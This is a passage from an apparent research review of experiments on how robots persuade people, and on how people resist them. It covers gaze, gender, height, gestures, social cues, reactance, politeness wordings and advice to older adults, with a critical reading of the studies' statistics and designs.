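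A remark that works at one point in an encounter can be useless at another. *Gaze-Speech Coordination Influences the Persuasiveness of Human-Robot Dialog in the Wild* (Fischer, Langedijk and colleagues, 2020) analysed 40 occasions on which the robot SMOOTH said "skål", the Danish for "cheers", at two classical concerts, a film preview and a bodybuilding convention. On six of them, the people it toasted had nothing to drink. Because SMOOTH carried the glasses on its back and had to turn so that people could reach them, it often toasted people who were no longer in front of it.

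Among people who had water, 13 of the 16 facing the robot lifted their glass and said "skål" back, although the robot had no glass. Of the 18 not facing it, 4 lifted their glass and 5 answered. These differences are significant, but the difference in drinking is not. Ten of the 16 drank at once, against 8 of the 18, a gap of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −15 to +51). The abstract's claim that almost all users drink immediately when the robot looks at them is therefore too strong. Some people who did not drink at once carried their water to their seats, so counting only immediate drinking may also miss part of the robot's influence. The laboratory studies avoided this problem by measuring how much people drank.

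A joke about sparkling water had a similar result. About 80% of those facing the robot laughed, compared with about 10% of the others, but the two groups drank about equally often. People joined in socially without necessarily doing what the exchange was meant to prompt.

These figures are also relevant to whether people treat the robot as social, but they can't show the direction of the influence because Fischer and colleagues did not randomly assign people to face the robot. Most of those who faced it had walked round it to take a glass and then returned to its front, which people who already regarded it as a conversation partner would be more likely to do. Section 6 considers the effects of a robot's gaze when experimenters control it. Appeals to expertise or to other people's choices, like those in the messages about water, depend on listeners believing that the robot is speaking to them.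 Laboratory participants have agreed to take that role, but passers-by may regard the robot as a drinks trolley that plays messages.

A robot's recommendations can have more effect when a person works beside it. In a trial in two bakeries, customers bought the bread that a robot recommended more often when the shop's clerks served customers alongside it, and the clerks found that this added little work. The robot may have gained credibility from the clerks, or customers may simply have taken the clerks' advice.

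## A robot's gender, height, gaze and gestures

People judge a human persuader partly by sex, height, facial expression and eye contact. Researchers can test these cues more cleanly with robots than with people, because they can change a robot's voice or height and keep everything else the same. The results still conflict, partly because the samples were small and each team chose its own way of giving a robot a gender or a trustworthy look.

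### Gender

Research on human persuaders gives no clear prediction about gender. Similarity makes a speaker more likeable, which favours a persuader of the listener's own sex, but attraction usually favours the opposite sex. Almost any result with robots would therefore fit one of these theories.

The best-known test comes from Siegel's (2009) MIT master's thesis, *Persuasive Robotics*. For six weeks at Boston's Museum of Science, a humanoid robot on a two-wheeled base asked visitors for donations. Siegel varied whether the robot's voice was male or female and, in other parts of the study, whether the robot touched visitors, how far away they were, and whether they could see the person operating it. Siegel published the gender results with Cynthia Breazeal and Michael Norton in a conference paper with the same main title.

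Visitors donated more often to the female robot. Men accounted for most of the difference, while women showed little preference. The ratings looked more like a cross-gender effect. Men rated the female robot as more credible and trustworthy, and women favoured the male robot, though only slightly on trust. The evidence that women respond better to a male robot therefore comes from their ratings rather than their donations.

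The robot's gender depended on its voice, so visitors may have been responding to other qualities of the voices, such as warmth or clarity. Using several voices of each gender would reduce that risk. The study also tested the effects of the robot's gender, the visitor's gender and their combination on four outcomes (donation, trust, credibility and engagement), which makes 12 tests. If no effect existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. The outcomes are probably correlated, which lowers that figure, but one or two of the weaker findings could easily be due to chance.

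In 2018, Sam Thellman and colleagues had a Nao robot give a speech, signalling its gender with a name, a voice and accessories. Women rated the robot as more persuasive than men did, but the robot's gender made no significant difference. This result and the museum study's could both be right, because these listeners only rated a speech, while the museum visitors had to decide about money. In the same year, Makenova and colleagues also gave a Nao a gendered name and voice but had it ask for donations, and the female robot received more. That agrees with the museum study that a female robot does better, but it doesn't show that people prefer the opposite gender.

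Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, varied a robot's gender and facial expression together. Their 72 participants (41 men and 31 women) played a game in which they chose ingredients for an alien's drink and could ask for advice from SociBot, a robot with an animated face projected onto a humanlike head. Participants started with 20 credits. Each of the ten choices cost one credit, or two with the robot's advice, and a correct choice won four. Asking was therefore worthwhile only for someone who thought the advice would raise their chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points, so the number of requests is a reasonable measure of trust.

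Ghazali and colleagues found that the robot's gender did not affect trust, whether measured by requests for advice or by questionnaire. However, people felt more reactance towards a robot of the opposite gender, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Every participant first met the robot as a "demonstrator" of their own gender, and the same machine then became the adviser, so only people in the opposite-gender group saw it change gender. The change may have annoyed them, which could partly explain the result.

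| Experiment | How the robot showed gender | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel, 2009 | Voice | Donations; ratings | Female robot received more, mostly from men; ratings favoured the opposite gender |
| Thellman and colleagues, 2018 | Name, voice and accessories | Ratings of a speech | No significant difference |
| Makenova and colleagues, 2018 | Name and voice | Donations; ratings | Female robot received more |
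| Ghazali and colleagues, 2018 | Face and voice | Requests for advice; ratings | No difference in trust; more reactance to the opposite gender |

With about 36 people per group, Ghazali and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so their finding on trust is compatible with a modest gender effect in either direction. Results favoured the female robot in both experiments that involved donations. This is the closest the studies come to a pattern, but it rests on only two experiments, conducted in different cultures.

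### A trustworthy face

The same experiment had a clearer result for facial features. The psychologist Alexander Todorov and colleagues had found that people trust faces with upturned eyebrows and lips, and distrust faces with lowered eyebrows and downturned lips. Those findings concerned first impressions, since participants judged pictures of strangers. Ghazali and colleagues put both kinds of face on SociBot and had people interact with it during a game that took about half an hour.

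The robot with the trustworthy face was more persuasive and aroused more trust and less reactance, even though it gave orders such as "You are obliged to pick the third design". The effect was therefore in the same direction as with human faces, but without a human adviser for comparison, it is unclear whether it was the same size.

When Ghazali and colleagues controlled for how much participants liked the robot, its face had no further effect on trusting beliefs or reactance, which suggests that the face worked by making the robot likeable. That is plausible, because upturned lips resemble a smile. But participants answered the questionnaire about the robot after the game, so people who had come to trust it may have liked it more as a result. Reactance predicted how much people said they trusted the robot but not how often they asked for its help.

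### Height

People tend to see taller people as more competent, dominant and persuasive, and to comply more with their requests. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested whether this holds for a robot that looks nothing like a person. They built a wheeled service table from stackable modules so they could make it 95 cm or 132 cm tall without changing its shape, colour or material.

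Forty-four students came for what they thought was a short computer task. The researcher told them the experiment was over and left to fetch their course credits. Meanwhile, a hidden operator steered the robot table into the room. The robot did not speak, but a tablet on top displayed an invitation to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire. They could stop after any set of 25 questions.

Students who met the short robot answered 132.9 questions on average, against 80.6 for those who met the tall one, the opposite of the human pattern. Faber and colleagues call the difference significant at p = 0.05, but their test statistic, F(1, 40) = 4.00, corresponds to p = .052, just above the usual .05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 105 extra questions, so the short robot's advantage could be negligible or large. If the true effect is as big as the observed one,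 an experiment would need about 45 people per group to have 80% power, twice as many as this one had.

Most students in both groups picked up the tablet (17 of 22 with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one), so the groups differed mostly in how long they carried on after the robot had backed away to give them space. This is odd if height works by making a request harder or easier to refuse. Faber and colleagues suggest that the short robot made a better impression. Participants reported less discomfort with it (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale, again at the edge of significance) and described it more positively in interviews, using words such as "cute". None of them mentioned height as a reason for helping.

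The students were sitting in armchairs, which may matter more than the robots' absolute height. A seated adult's eyes are roughly 110 to 120 cm above the floor, so the short robot was probably below eye level and the tall one above it. A height of 132 cm would look small to someone standing. The experiment might therefore show that people dislike a robot that is above their eye level, which would not conflict with the finding about tall people.

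Faber and colleagues report that earlier experiments on robot height had mixed results. Irene Rae and colleagues found in 2013 that when a telepresence robot, which carries a remote person's video image, was shorter than the participant, its operator had less authority and the participant felt more dominant. Michael Walters and colleagues found in 2009 that people saw taller humanoids as more conscientious and shorter ones as more neurotic. But Yutaka Hiroi and Akinori Ito found that people preferred talking to a robot that stood below their eye level, and Michiel Joosse and colleagues found that shorter robots seemed safer and more comfortable to deal with.

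These results conflict less than they appear to. Rae's participants were talking to a person through a machine, so we would expect a rule about people to apply. The other studies mostly measured impressions, and someone can see a tall robot as conscientious and still feel more comfortable with a short one. Neither impression shows what people will do when the robot asks for something. The experiment with a six-foot industrial robot in section 2 measured behaviour and found no advantage for the large robot, but it differed from the small ones in much more than height.

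### Gaze and gestures

People comply more with a person who looks at them. The psychologist Chris Kleinke showed this in 1977 by having experimenters gaze at and touch strangers while asking for something. Listeners also think better of a speaker whose gestures fit the words. Researchers can control where a robot looks in the laboratory, which they could not do in the Danish trials with SMOOTH.

In an experiment published in 2012, Vijay Chidambaram, Yueh-Hsuan Chiang and Bilge Mutlu compared a robot's bodily signals with its vocal ones. A humanoid robot called Wakamaru made suggestions, and they measured how far people changed their choices to match. People followed the robot more when it used its body (moving closer, looking at them and gesturing) than when it did not. An expressive tone of voice made no significant difference. Participants did not rate any version of the robot as more persuasive,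 although some versions had evidently persuaded them more.

The experiment tested the bodily signals together, so it can't show which of them were responsible for the effect. The finding that bodily signals persuade more than vocal ones is also uncertain. In a 2014 experiment by Ilaria Baroni and colleagues, a Nao robot encouraged children to eat fruit and vegetables. Both kinds of signal led the children to set higher goals, but the vocal ones worked better. The vocal version included motivational speech as well as changes in speed and pitch, so the robot also said different things, which may explain why the order reversed.

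Studies of a robot's gaze have had mixed results. Kazuhiko Shinozawa and colleagues found in the early 2000s that people followed a robot's suggestions more often when it looked at them. Faber and colleagues describe a 2016 donation experiment by Paul Wills and colleagues in which people complied more when the robot looked at them and changed its expression at appropriate moments. But in another experiment, people complied about equally whether a Nao robot looked away, stared constantly, or looked at them only when it disagreed with them.

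Some of these signals give people information as well as making a robot seem sociable. Henny Admoni and colleagues had a Nao look and point at the answer it was suggesting, and this raised compliance significantly only when the task was difficult. Pointing shows people what the robot means, which they need more when they are struggling. In a 2012 experiment by Lilia Moshkina, people responded sooner to a robot's request to evacuate when it seemed nervous or afraid, and fear is a reason to think there is danger.

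Gestures can also change how close people stand to a robot. In work by Kayako Nakagawa and colleagues, a small robot cupped its hands round its mouth and asked people to come closer, as if to whisper. People then worked longer on a dull task of writing out equations, and in a field trial more people printed a coupon that the robot recommended. Lowering the robot's voice did not help, so the gesture mattered rather than the whisper. But because the gesture also brought people closer, the effect might come from distance.

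Differences like these make it hard to say whether the effects of gestures transfer from people to robots. *The Design and Observed Effects of Robot-performed Manual Gestures* (2023), a systematic review, calls for better replicability, external validity and measurement instruments.

### Two papers that seem to disagree

Two papers by Jaap Ham and colleagues, from 2011 and 2015, almost certainly report the same experiment, in which a robot told a story with or without gaze and gestures. Both describe the same design with 48 participants and reach the same conclusions, and the later paper is presented as adding literature and theoretical discussion to the earlier one. Liu and colleagues cite them as conflicting evidence in their review, claiming that gaze and gestures strengthened each other in the 2011 paper but did not interact in the 2015 paper. But the 2015 paper, *Combining Robotic Persuasive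 Strategies* (Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan), also reports a strong interaction (p = .001). The review's own table gives both papers the same result, so the conflict seems to be a mistake in its text.

In an experiment at the National University of Singapore, a Nao told "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" to two listeners at a time, using movements copied from a professional actor. Nao's eyes are fixed lights, so it "gazed" by turning its head from one listener to the other. In the no-gaze conditions it looked at a point between them. Afterwards each listener rated the lying boy on nine scales from −3 to +3, such as "bad" to "good". Ham and colleagues took a lower rating as a sign that the story had persuaded the listener that lying is wrong.

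| | Without gestures | With gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot did not look at listeners | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Robot looked at listeners | 0.45 | 0.07 |

According to the published summary, gaze independently made the robot more persuasive, and gestures helped when combined with gaze. The averages support a narrower conclusion, which is that gesturing without looking at listeners is fairly clearly worse than doing neither. Gaze comes out ahead overall only because gesturing without it did so badly. Without gestures, the robot that looked at its listeners did slightly worse than the one that did not (0.45 against 0.27, where lower is more persuasive). Adding gestures to gaze lowered the rating from 0.45 to 0.07, but that difference was not significant (p = .10). With about 12 people per cell, the experiment also cannot distinguish the best robot, which used both, from the one that did neither (0.07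 against 0.27).

Ham and colleagues suggest that listeners in that condition thought the robot was trying to persuade the other person. That explanation fits the set-up poorly, because the robot was looking between the two listeners, not at either one. The listeners may just have found it strange to watch a robot gesture at empty space.

Ham and colleagues excluded a quarter of the 64 participants because their answers about whether the robot had looked at them did not match the condition they were in. Excluding people for how they responded can bias a comparison, as it did in the Goslar experiment in section 3, but here an analysis of all 64 gave the same pattern. A more serious problem is that no group rated the boy without hearing the robot. Every group rated him at or slightly above the neutral point, so the story may not have changed anyone's mind about lying, whichever way the robot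 told it.

Counting this experiment twice, once on each side, makes the literature look larger and more contradictory than it is. The experiment's bad result for gestures without gaze is also evidence against social agency theory, which predicts that each additional social signal makes an artificial persuader more effective. An earlier experiment from the same research group, by Suzanne Vossen and colleagues, found that giving an artificial adviser either a voice or a robot body made it more persuasive, but giving it both was no more persuasive than giving it one. This fits better with the media equation, which holds that a single social cue can be enough.

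### Human likeness

If people apply human social rules to robots because robots resemble people, a more humanlike robot should persuade better. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch tested the broader claim that human likeness improves human-robot interaction. Humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, and it helped more consistently with social robots than with other robots. Humanlike design did not improve perceived safety, empathy or task performance.

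Most of those studies measured how people perceived the robot, so the average is only limited evidence about persuasion. People's ratings of a robot have repeatedly failed to match their behaviour. In the Singapore experiment, gaze and gestures changed how listeners judged the boy but had no significant effect on how humanlike, likeable or intelligent they found the robot. Chidambaram and colleagues likewise changed what people chose without changing how persuasive they thought the robot was. A designer could make a robot more humanlike and improve its ratings without increasing compliance.

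Experiments that measured persuasion directly provide little consistent evidence that human likeness makes a robot more persuasive. In some early studies, introducing a robot as having "a mind of its own" did not reliably increase compliance. Students in the height experiment volunteered to answer dozens of questions for a table, and the obedience experiments in section 2 found no significant advantage for a humanoid over a Roomba.

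## Resistance to a persuading robot

People who don't do what a robot asks may be indifferent or may be resisting, but most of the experiments described so far counted both as non-compliance. Two theories about human persuaders deal with resistance. The psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that people who sense a threat to their freedom may do the opposite of what someone asks. The persuasion knowledge model, by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, holds that people learn how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them and may discount a message when they notice such an attempt. If both theories transfer, a robot should meet resistance when it gives orders or has something to sell.

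### How researchers measure reactance

To measure reactance, robot researchers usually follow James Dillard and Lijiang Shen, who treat it as a blend of anger and negative thoughts. Participants rate how angry or irritated the robot made them and report what they were thinking.

Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, also define reactance as behaviour, using a formula from research on clinical reminder systems. Let A be the action the robot asks for, N a situation that calls for it, and S the robot's request. People comply if P(A | N, S) > P(A | N, no S), and they show reactance if P(A | N, S) < P(A | N, no S). Suppose 30% of people in a canteen take a glass of water without being asked. If 40% take one when a robot asks them to, they are complying, and if only 20% do, they are showing reactance.

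Measures of refusal and of anger can give different results. Somebody asked to drink water may refuse because they aren't thirsty, without any anger, or may feel annoyed and drink it anyway. Boos and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both, and checking first that people heard and understood the request. Measuring refusal also requires a comparison group that receives no request, which few of the experiments on robots' requests have had. Even with such a group, the average can hide defiance, because a request that persuades some people and provokes just as many others into refusing leaves the overall rate unchanged.

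### Commands and threats

The simplest prediction is that orders provoke more reactance than suggestions. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, tested this with robots that had to clean a space somebody was using. The researchers tried fifteen ways of getting the person to give way, including explaining the goal, humour, thanking, annoyance, commands and threats. One study (61 people) was set in an imagined train station and the other (93 people) in an imagined home. Both included a humanoid robot, a mechanical one and a human who used the same strategies.

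Friendly and neutral strategies were more acceptable than negative ones and gained more compliance, while threats and commands led to reactance and fear. Some strategies worked only for a robot or only for a human, so the media equation does not hold for all of them. In the train station scenario, politeness and trust predicted whether people found a strategy acceptable, but interpersonal power predicted whether they complied. People might therefore find a polite robot acceptable and still not comply. Both studies took place online, so no participant had to move out of the way of a physical robot.

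Babel and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In 2010 Maaike Roubroeks, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden found that people had more negative thoughts when a robot gave a command than when it made a suggestion, and that the difference grew when the robot's goal conflicted with their own. In the second experiment, two Nao robots used ten persuasive strategies on 200 people in a guessing game. The strategies did not differ in persuasiveness, but participants rated the threat worst. The results for commands and threats mostly agree about people's feelings, but they provide much less evidence about whether people do the opposite of what the robot wants.

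### Social cues that calm people and social cues that annoy them

Researchers disagree more about the robot's manner. A face and an expressive voice might soften an order, as a smile does between people, or they might make it feel more like pressure from somebody, which is harder to ignore than text. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden found evidence of the second effect in *When Artificial Social Agents Try to Persuade People* (2011). They gave people online advice about saving energy as text alone, text with a picture of a robot, or text with a short film of it. Both the picture and the film provoked more reactance than the text alone.

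Aimi Ghazali and colleagues in Eindhoven later ran a series of experiments on the same question, with apparently opposite results. Their 2017 conference paper, *Pardon the rude robot*, reported that social cues reduced reactance to controlling language, such as "you must" instead of "you could". In a companion paper, *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise, Sociability* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2017), an adviser used forceful or mild language to try to change people's choices in a game. The adviser was text on a screen, a robot with elementary social cues or a robot with advanced ones. Participants picked the robot with advanced cues as the most expert adviser but the text as the most trusted.

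In the group's *Poker Face Influence* (2018), participants played a decision-making game and received persuasive messages as text, from a SociBot with minimal social cues, or from a SociBot with enhanced ones. The minimal robot provoked the least reactance. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared a robot that spoke and blinked with one that also moved its head, changed its expression and varied its tone. More cues caused more reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task.

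| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Effect of adding social cues |
|---|---|---|
| Roubroeks and colleagues, 2011 | Text; text with picture; text with film | More reactance |
| *Pardon the rude robot*, 2017 | Social cues and controlling language | Less reactance to controlling language |
| *Poker Face Influence*, 2018 | Text; minimal robot; enhanced robot | Least reactance with the minimal robot |
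| *The influence of social cues*, 2018 | Non-robotic agent; minimal robot; enhanced robot | More reactance, above all among involved people |

Several differences between the 2017 and 2018 studies could explain their conflicting results. The 2017 finding concerns the effect of social cues when a message is rude, whereas the 2018 experiments compared advisers with more and fewer cues. A friendly face may help a robot that says "you must" but add nothing, or even seem pushy, when the message is already mild. The 2018 experiments could not test this because they did not vary how forceful the language was.

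"Adding social cues" also covers two different changes, replacing text with a robot and making a plain robot more expressive. In *Poker Face Influence*, switching from text to a robot lowered reactance, but making the robot more expressive raised it. The 2017 benefit could have come mainly from the switch to a robot, in which case the papers hardly conflict. Involvement may matter too, because people who care about a choice have more to lose when someone else tries to make it for them.

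The type of cue could also matter. *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues*, a 2019 paper from the same group, varied cues that respond to the user, such as copying the user's head movements. More of these cues went with less reactance and more liking. People may see a robot as considerate when it responds to them and as manipulative when it only displays expressions.

When Ghazali and colleagues chose forceful wording for their experiment on trustworthy faces (section 6), they cited their own 2017 study as evidence that forceful language from a robot raises compliance and lowers reactance. This claim goes beyond the finding in the study's title, because social cues can make a rude message less irritating while leaving it at least as irritating as a polite one. It also contradicts the experiments by Roubroeks and colleagues, in which controlling language increased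 reactance.

### Disapproval as feedback

A robot's disapproval can work better than its praise, even though reactance theory might seem to predict that people respond badly to criticism. In Ham and Midden's washing-machine experiments (section 5), people saved more energy after negative feedback than after positive feedback, whether the feedback was social or factual. Negative social feedback from the robot had the strongest effect.

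One explanation is that disapproval and praise carry different information. "You are using too much" gives people a reason to change the settings, while "well done" tells them they can stop. Since factual feedback showed the same pattern, this explanation doesn't depend on people caring what a robot thinks. But it would not explain the extra effect of the robot's own disapproval.

Disapproval also differs from an order because it evaluates a choice the person has already made and leaves the next one open, so it need not threaten their freedom. That would reconcile the result with the findings of Babel and colleagues, whose negative strategies included commands and threats. But participants in the energy experiments had little at stake in a simulated wash, and people might react differently to a robot that scolded them every day at home.

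### A robot that asks people to stand up

Psychologists call attempts to influence somebody's health habits social control. Between people, appeals to the relationship ("I'd be happier if you ate healthier") tend to work better than health information. But in an online study by Jiaxin Xu and colleagues, people who watched videos of a robot urging them to sit less reported weaker intentions to change and more reactance after relationship appeals than after health appeals.

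Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, repeated the comparison with a robot in the room. At Eindhoven University of Technology, 135 people sat on a sofa and played a guessing game for about ten minutes with Misty, a 36 cm tall robot that had a childlike voice and that a hidden operator controlled. Misty then said it needed five minutes to prepare a questionnaire and encouraged people to walk around. It told some people that walking around would make it happy, and others that research shows active breaks improve health.

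| | Relationship appeal (68 people) | Health appeal (67 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time active, out of 307 seconds | 207 | 164 |
| Active for the whole break | 25 | 12 |
| Never stood up | 4 | 7 |
| Felt threat to freedom (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.56 | 2.43 |

This time the relationship appeal worked better, by 43 seconds (95% confidence interval about 6 to 80). The team had looked at the data halfway through, found no significant effect of the appeal and then recruited more people, which raises the risk of a false positive. To allow for this, the team used a stricter threshold of .0294, and the final result (p = .01) still passed. Misty's expression may also have contributed, because the robot looked slightly concerned during the relationship appeal and neutral during the health appeal.

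Neither appeal made people feel very pressured. The confidence interval for the difference in felt threat runs from about −0.3 to +0.6 points, which rules out a large difference. Xu and colleagues give several reasons why the video study found more reactance: its participants could compare several appeals, never met the robot, and only imagined that they had been sitting for a long time. Feelings of reactance may therefore depend as much on how researchers present a message as on the message itself.

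Half of the participants returned a week later. They were active for 59 seconds less on average, and the number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18 of 66. Either growing defiance or boredom could explain these changes. Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off or that people felt less need to be polite. The study had no comparison group that received no request, so it can't show how many people would have stood up anyway after ten minutes on a sofa.

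### An appeal that made opinions worse

An attempt to persuade backfires when it moves people's attitudes in the opposite direction from the one intended. One explanation from research on human persuasion is the matching hypothesis, which holds that emotional appeals suit opinions based on feelings and logical appeals suit opinions based on reasoning. An emotional appeal to someone who prefers logic can therefore backfire.

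Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, tested this online with 115 people. They asked for opinions about robot psychologists, and the first author classified each answer as emotional or reasoned. Participants then watched a video of Pepper. In the emotional version, the robot told the story of a woman who was depressed after losing her child. In the logical version, it listed its advantages as a therapist, including its immunity to patients' negative emotions. Participants rated robot psychologists before and after the video on a scale from −12 to +12.

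The published averages and test statistics imply the following results.

| Basis of opinion | Appeal | People | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Emotional | 39 | −0.1 |
| Feelings | Logical | 42 | −1.7 |
| Reasoning | Emotional | 16 | −3.7 |
| Reasoning | Logical | 18 | 0.0 |

The pattern fits the matching hypothesis, and the interaction between opinion and appeal is significant (p = .014). But no group became more favourable on average. Matching the appeal to the person only kept ratings from falling, so the experiment is better evidence that a robot's appeal can fail than that it can succeed. The experiment also had no group that saw no appeal, so ratings could have fallen because people had thought about robot psychologists for longer.

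The specific evidence for backfire is limited. Alam and colleagues separately analysed people whose ratings fell, so their main comparison involves nine people who heard the emotional appeal and eight who heard the logical one. Among everyone with a reasoned opinion, the emotional appeal did 3.7 points worse (95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 7).

Two design choices also make the cause uncertain. Pepper had an Indian accent in the emotional video and a British one in the logical video, so people may have been responding to the voice. The researchers chose the accents because the scripts alone did not differ enough in how much emotion they aroused. They also classified complete rejection of robot psychologists as an emotional opinion. People who gave the lowest ratings had little room to lower them, which would make backfire look rarer in the emotional group.

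### When the robot has something to sell

Pepper was recommending itself for a job, and many listeners would be suspicious of a human who did that. In the persuasion knowledge model, persuaders use what they know about the listener, and listeners use what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion tactics. A compliment that seems kind from a friend can therefore seem calculated from a salesperson.

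*Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) applies the model to shops in five experiments on the type of salesclerk, the intention to persuade and the robot's appearance. Humanlike robots seemed less sincere when they were trying to persuade customers, and this affected customers' attitudes and behaviour. The result goes against the usual advice to make service robots more humanlike. A humanlike robot seems to be pretending to be a helpful person while working for a shop that wants a sale, whereas customers can see a machine-like robot as a display.

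Doubts about sincerity do not always reduce compliance. In the wrist-turning experiment (section 5), people who doubted Pepper's sincerity showed no sign of exercising less. This is probably because Pepper gained nothing from the exercise, whereas the people behind a shop's robot profit if the customer says yes. If this explanation is right, human likeness should harm a robot's persuasiveness less when it encourages patients to exercise than when it sells shoes. No single experiment seems to have compared the two settings.

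### Robots that choose their own arguments

The robots in these experiments mostly followed scripts. A robot that runs on a language model can answer objections and change tactics, so its designers don't know in advance what it will say. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, propose the knowledge-based persuasion model for such robots, chatbots and other generative agents. The model starts with what the agent knows, whereas Friestad and Wright were mainly interested in what the listener knows.

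The model distinguishes self-knowledge (the agent's role and personality), user-knowledge (such as the person's preferences and earlier answers) and context-knowledge (the topic, the surroundings and persuasive strategies). This knowledge shapes what the agent says and how it says it. The user's attitudes to the message and the agent then determine how well the attempt to persuade succeeds. Researchers can test the model by changing the information in the agent's instructions and observing the effect.

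In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a text agent based on GPT-4. They shifted their decisions more toward its recommendations when it had information about them or about the decision. Giving it a particular personality had no significant effect, although the researchers note that the study had limited power. Agents without background information sometimes invented facts. The test involved no robot, and it left out the middle step of the model, the agent's persuasive behaviour, because reliable measures of it are lacking.

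The model barely covers resistance. It lists people's ability to recognise persuasion among the background factors that researchers should record, whereas that ability is central to Friestad and Wright's model. This omission matters more when an agent has a lot of information about its user, because a personalised argument can seem either thoughtful or intrusive.

The earlier pilot with a physical robot, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, had 12 participants, four in each of three versions. Pepper, running on GPT-4 Turbo, asked them to reconsider how they had divided money among charities, lessons among school subjects and ingredients in a meal. They followed 22 of its 36 suggestions (61%). This is weak evidence of how persuasive the robot was, because nobody reconsidered their decisions without its advice and because it asked for small changes. In the charity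 task, its concrete suggestions were always to move just 10 of 100 francs.

One of the 12 participants, the 32-year-old woman mentioned in section 5, found the robot unpersuasive but followed all three of its suggestions. She was the only one with previous experience of robots and the only one who said she would not use this one in real life. In one of her conversations, Pepper stopped trying to persuade her, contrary to its instructions. She may have gone along because moving a few francs or grams was easier than arguing. Under the knowledge-based model, her poor attitudes to the robot and its message should have made her less likely to comply. A single case can't refute the model, but this one fits the repeated finding that people's ratings of a robot don't predict what they do.

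### Does resistance transfer more reliably than persuasion?

One finding that probably transfers is that commands and threats mostly provoke negative thoughts, anger or fear, whether they come from robots or people. The results for robots are more consistent here than for most of the techniques in sections 3 to 5. Few of these experiments included a human persuader, however, so they mostly show that the effect has the same direction, not whether it is the same size. Social cues had less consistent effects, reducing reactance in some experiments and increasing it in others.

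Differences in measurement also make resistance look stronger in this comparison. Reactance experiments mostly use questionnaires about feelings, while many persuasion experiments measure what people do. People can object to a robot and still do as it asks. Many of those who argued with the robot in Manitoba carried on renaming files, and in Toronto most people changed their answers even for the authoritative Pepper (section 2).

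None of these experiments has shown that a robot's request made people less likely to do something than if it hadn't asked, which is the behaviour that makes reactance theory important. The backfire in Alam and colleagues' study comes closest, but it was a change in ratings after a video. Robots can evidently annoy people in some of the same ways that other people do, but it is still unclear whether that annoyance makes people defy them.

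## Robots that advise older adults, patients and children

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, passers-by or online volunteers, but designers often have other users in mind. Langedijk and Fischer, for example, had care-home residents in mind but tested their messages about drinking water on other people (section 5). Studies of older adults, patients and children are scarcer, and many record what people thought of a robot rather than what they did because of it.

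### Polite advice in a retirement home

Telling an old person to "drink some water" can sound patronising. Hammer, Lugrin and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Politeness Strategies and Their Persuasiveness for a Robotic Elderly Assistant*, looked for better wordings. They drew on Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, which holds that people want others to approve of them and to leave them free to act, and that speakers soften requests to respect both wishes. Reactance theory similarly holds that people defend their freedom to act, so a polite robot should meet less resistance.

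The team wrote three pieces of advice (drink some water, open the window and go for a walk) in eight wordings each. Twenty German speakers aged 25 to 45 read them and rated how polite and how persuasive each was, from 1 to 7. Residents of a retirement home then heard the same sentences from Reeti, a white robot 44 cm tall with an expressive head, and rated them, apparently on the same scale. The residents were aged 50 to 100 and needed some care but did not have dementia. Fourteen began the session, which took up to an hour, and ten finished. The table gives average ratings for five of the eight wordings.

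| Wording | Younger adults: polite | Younger adults: persuasive | Residents: polite | Residents: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drink some water" | 2.27 | 4.11 | 4.58 | 4.98 |
| "I would like you to drink some water" | 4.42 | 4.40 | 5.40 | 5.10 |
| "We should drink some water" | 4.98 | 4.64 | 5.10 | 4.97 |
| "How about drinking some water?" | 5.78 | 3.76 | 5.80 | 4.97 |
| "Did you think about drinking some water?" | 3.58 | 3.16 | 5.58 | 5.16 |

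Both groups found the question the most polite wording and the command the least polite. The younger adults found some wordings more persuasive than others, though not always the polite ones. The residents rated all eight wordings about equally persuasive, with averages between 4.73 and 5.16. The published test statistics fit 30 sets of ratings, so the analysis counted each resident's answers about the three pieces of advice as if they came from three people. Even so, the differences were not significant, but with only ten residents, wording could still matter a good deal.

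The residents rated nearly everything highly. Several of them told the robot about their childhoods and families, and one wanted to hug it, so they may have been rating the robot more than its sentences. Age may not be the only reason the groups differed, since the younger adults read the advice and the residents heard a robot speak it. Hammer and colleagues suggest that a robot could use more persuasive wordings for important advice, such as taking medicine, and politer ones for the rest. However, the residents' ratings don't show which wordings those would be, and neither study recorded whether participants drank any water.

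### A third box of supplements

In an experiment at the University of Plymouth, 30 people aged 60 to 80 came one at a time to a laboratory furnished like a living room. An actor playing a pharmacy dispenser gave each of them two boxes of fictional supplements, chosen to match symptoms they had reported, and said that the robot, a Nao, was acting as a professional health adviser. For half the participants, the robot only answered questions about the two boxes. For the others, it also recommended a third supplement that the dispenser had not mentioned. The robot ran without a hidden operator.

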